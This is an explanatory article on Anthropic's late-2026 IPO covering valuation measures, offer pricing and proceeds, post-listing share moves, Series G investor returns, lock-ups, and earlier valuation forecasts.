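The $1.02 trillion valuation isn't directly comparable with the $965 billion of Series H, because private rounds count fully diluted shares and the $1.02 trillion figure did not. The valuation was only 6% higher, but the $78 share price was 32% above the $58.90 that Series H buyers had paid, adjusted for the split. Sorace (2026), in *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*, reported that $1.02 trillion fell well short of the $1.5 trillion discussed earlier. If the earlier figure was fully diluted, as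 seems likely, the target had fallen by only about 7%.

The confusion continued once trading began. Shortly after noon on the first day, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share, when the fully diluted value was about $1.7 trillion. The same page listed 7.58 billion outstanding shares, which at that price would make the company worth only $728 billion. That share count probably covers only Class A, the class that the public can buy.

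### The final price and proceeds

Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique told Reuters that asking for less than people expected lets investors bid the price up. Investors did so, and on November 18 Anthropic set the price at $83, above the top of its range, and raised the number of shares by 19% to 980 million. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reported that the offering initially raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June.

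The total grew again when the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to investors, fully used their option to buy another 147 million shares at $83. Banks typically sell these extra shares at the start without owning them. If the price then falls below the offer price, they buy the shares they need in the market, which helps support the price. Otherwise, they buy them from the company.

Anthropic published the final figures on November 20.

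| | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New shares sold to the public | 1,103.4 million | $91.6 billion |
| Shares sold by existing holders | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion |
| Public offering, total | 1,127.0 million | $93.5 billion |
| Private placement with seven suppliers | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion |
| Everything | 1,440.3 million | $119.5 billion |

Anthropic received about $117.5 billion before fees from the public offering, nearly four times the Series G total. Existing holders also sold shares, as The Information had reported they might, but they supplied only 2% of those offered.

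### The share price since November 19

The stock opened on Nasdaq at $111.50 on November 19, 34% above the offer price. It closed at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The main US indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day. The stock closed at $88.30 on November 20 and below $83 the following week. By then the banks had taken their extra shares from Anthropic, so they no longer had to buy any in the market.

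The stock then recovered quickly. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reported that it closed at $121.04 on December 3, after six straight days of gains, up nearly 50% from its lowest close, which must have been about $82. The stock kept rising when Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was delaying its next model, so the delay does not seem to have worried shareholders much.

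Some investors may have bought the stock because they expected it to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange. Anthropic joins on December 21, and funds that track the index will have to own the stock. New companies once waited months to join, but now need only 15 days of trading. The official announcement came after the market closed on December 3, so the addition can explain the earlier gains only if investors predicted it, which the new rule made fairly easy.

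The stock reached a record $124.17 on the morning of December 4, then fell to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market opening, 每日经济新闻 reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

### What a Series G investor gained

A fund that put $10 million into Series G at $259.14 a share bought about 38,590 shares. After the split it had 385,900, at a cost of $25.91 each. A little over nine months after the investment, they were worth $32.0 million at the listing price of $83, or 3.2 times what the fund had paid.

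The valuation rose 3.9 times, from $380 billion to $1.5 trillion, which again exaggerates the gain.

| Price on or after November 18, 2026 | Share price | Multiple of Series G cost | Value of $10 million invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | 3.2 | $32.0 million |
| First trade | $111.50 | 4.3 | $43.0 million |
| First day's close | About $97 | 3.7 | $37.4 million |
| Lowest close | About $82 | 3.2 | $31.6 million |
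| Close on December 3 | $121.04 | 4.7 | $46.7 million |

Series G investors who paid the full price and public investors in November happened to buy almost the same number of shares, about 1.13 billion each, adjusted for the split. The Series G investors paid $29.2 billion, and the public investors paid $93.5 billion.

At the listing price, investors who bought in September 2025, five months before Series G, had made 5.9 times their money, and Series H buyers had made 1.4 times theirs in under six months. The holder of the cheapest Series G shares, almost certainly Amazon, had made about 40 times its money, but it had lent that money years earlier.

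### Why the gain was still mostly on paper

Most people who owned Anthropic shares before the listing could not sell them freely in December. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, though some shares may be released after about 180 days. Series G funds probably accepted similar terms, since banks normally ask all large holders to sign a lock-up, but their release dates may differ. The table above shows what their shares would fetch if they could sell before those dates. In the days before December 3, the value of the $10 million investment moved by about $15 million while the fund could not sell.

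The restrictions also affect the price. The public offering covered less than 9% of the outstanding shares, so for each share that could be traded freely, about ten could not yet be sold. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that this supply could put downward pressure on the stock over the following year. If a quarter of the restricted shares were released at once, the number available to trade would more than triple. Traders know roughly when the restrictions will end and may sell in advance, so the price may not drop on the day itself. But a price that depends on so few shares being available is a poor guide to what all the holders could get.

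The size of their holdings is a further problem for the largest investors. If GIC and Coatue each put $1.5 billion into the round, as the Financial Times reported, each got about 58 million shares, equal to 5% of the number sold to the public. Neither could sell that many in a few days without pushing the price down.

Investors in these funds will receive less than the amounts in the table, because private funds usually keep a share of the profit, often about a fifth. Losing the liquidation preference, which was the right to get $25.91 back, matters little to Series G holders for now. The stock would have to fall 79% from its December 3 close before they would need it.

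Still, even in the worst week of trading so far, the round's investors had a gain of more than three times what they paid. Those who needed cash could also have sold shares in the offering, if Anthropic allowed it, though existing shareholders kept nearly all of their shares.

### The forecasts and the outcome

In June, Fortune reported that Anthropic was widely expected to seek a valuation of $1 trillion or more. Axios noted at the time that no company had ever listed in the US above $1 trillion, and that three might do so in 2026. SpaceX and Anthropic did, while OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. After June, forecasts of Anthropic's valuation rose and fell by hundreds of billions of dollars.

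| Date (2026) | Whose figure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| June | General expectation | $1 trillion or more |
| August | Six investors in Anthropic | $2 trillion or more, in October |
| End of September | Guidance to investors | Close to $2 trillion |
| Before the roadshow | Under discussion with investors | $1.5 trillion |
| November 10 | Top of the price range, fully diluted | $1.4 trillion |
| November 18 | Offer price, fully diluted | $1.5 trillion |

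The six investors gave their figure to the Financial Times. Executives had not settled on a target even in private, according to *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* (Dina, 2026). One reason to discount the investors' figure is that people who own a stock before its listing gain from high expectations.

The investors' reasoning was better than the outcome suggests. A value of $2 trillion was 43 times the $47 billion run-rate revenue that Anthropic had reported in May, but only 17 to 20 times the $100 billion to $120 billion they expected by the end of the year. The $1.5 trillion offer price was 18 or 19 times the run rate at the end of October, which was about $81 billion. The public therefore paid roughly the multiple the investors had in mind, but on revenue that had not yet reached their forecast.

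One of the six went further, arguing that a company growing 800% a year should be worth at least 30 times revenue, or $3 trillion. Revenue grew even faster than that, reaching about twelve times its year-earlier level in the third quarter. Buyers in November seem to have given more weight to the slower growth over the summer and the drop in technology stocks. Varun Datta of the investment firm Truth Ventures told Reuters that even at $78, the price already reflected much of Anthropic's future success.

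Short-term forecasts were more accurate. Before trading began, the brokers IG and CMC quoted the stock at about 20% above the offer price, and it closed the first day 17% above that price. That close would suggest that Anthropic sold its new shares for about $15 billion too little, but the stock closed below $83 a few days later, which would suggest that the offer price was slightly too high.

Anthropic fell short of a $2 trillion valuation at the offering but briefly exceeded it on a fully diluted basis when trading opened, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. At the December 3 close, it was worth about $2.2 trillion on the same basis, or $1.58 trillion counting only outstanding shares. Around the time of the listing, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave Anthropic a 44% chance of reaching $1.75 trillion by December 31. The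 choice of share count could decide that bet, because reaching $1.75 trillion takes a share price of about $97 with fully diluted shares and about $134 with outstanding ones.
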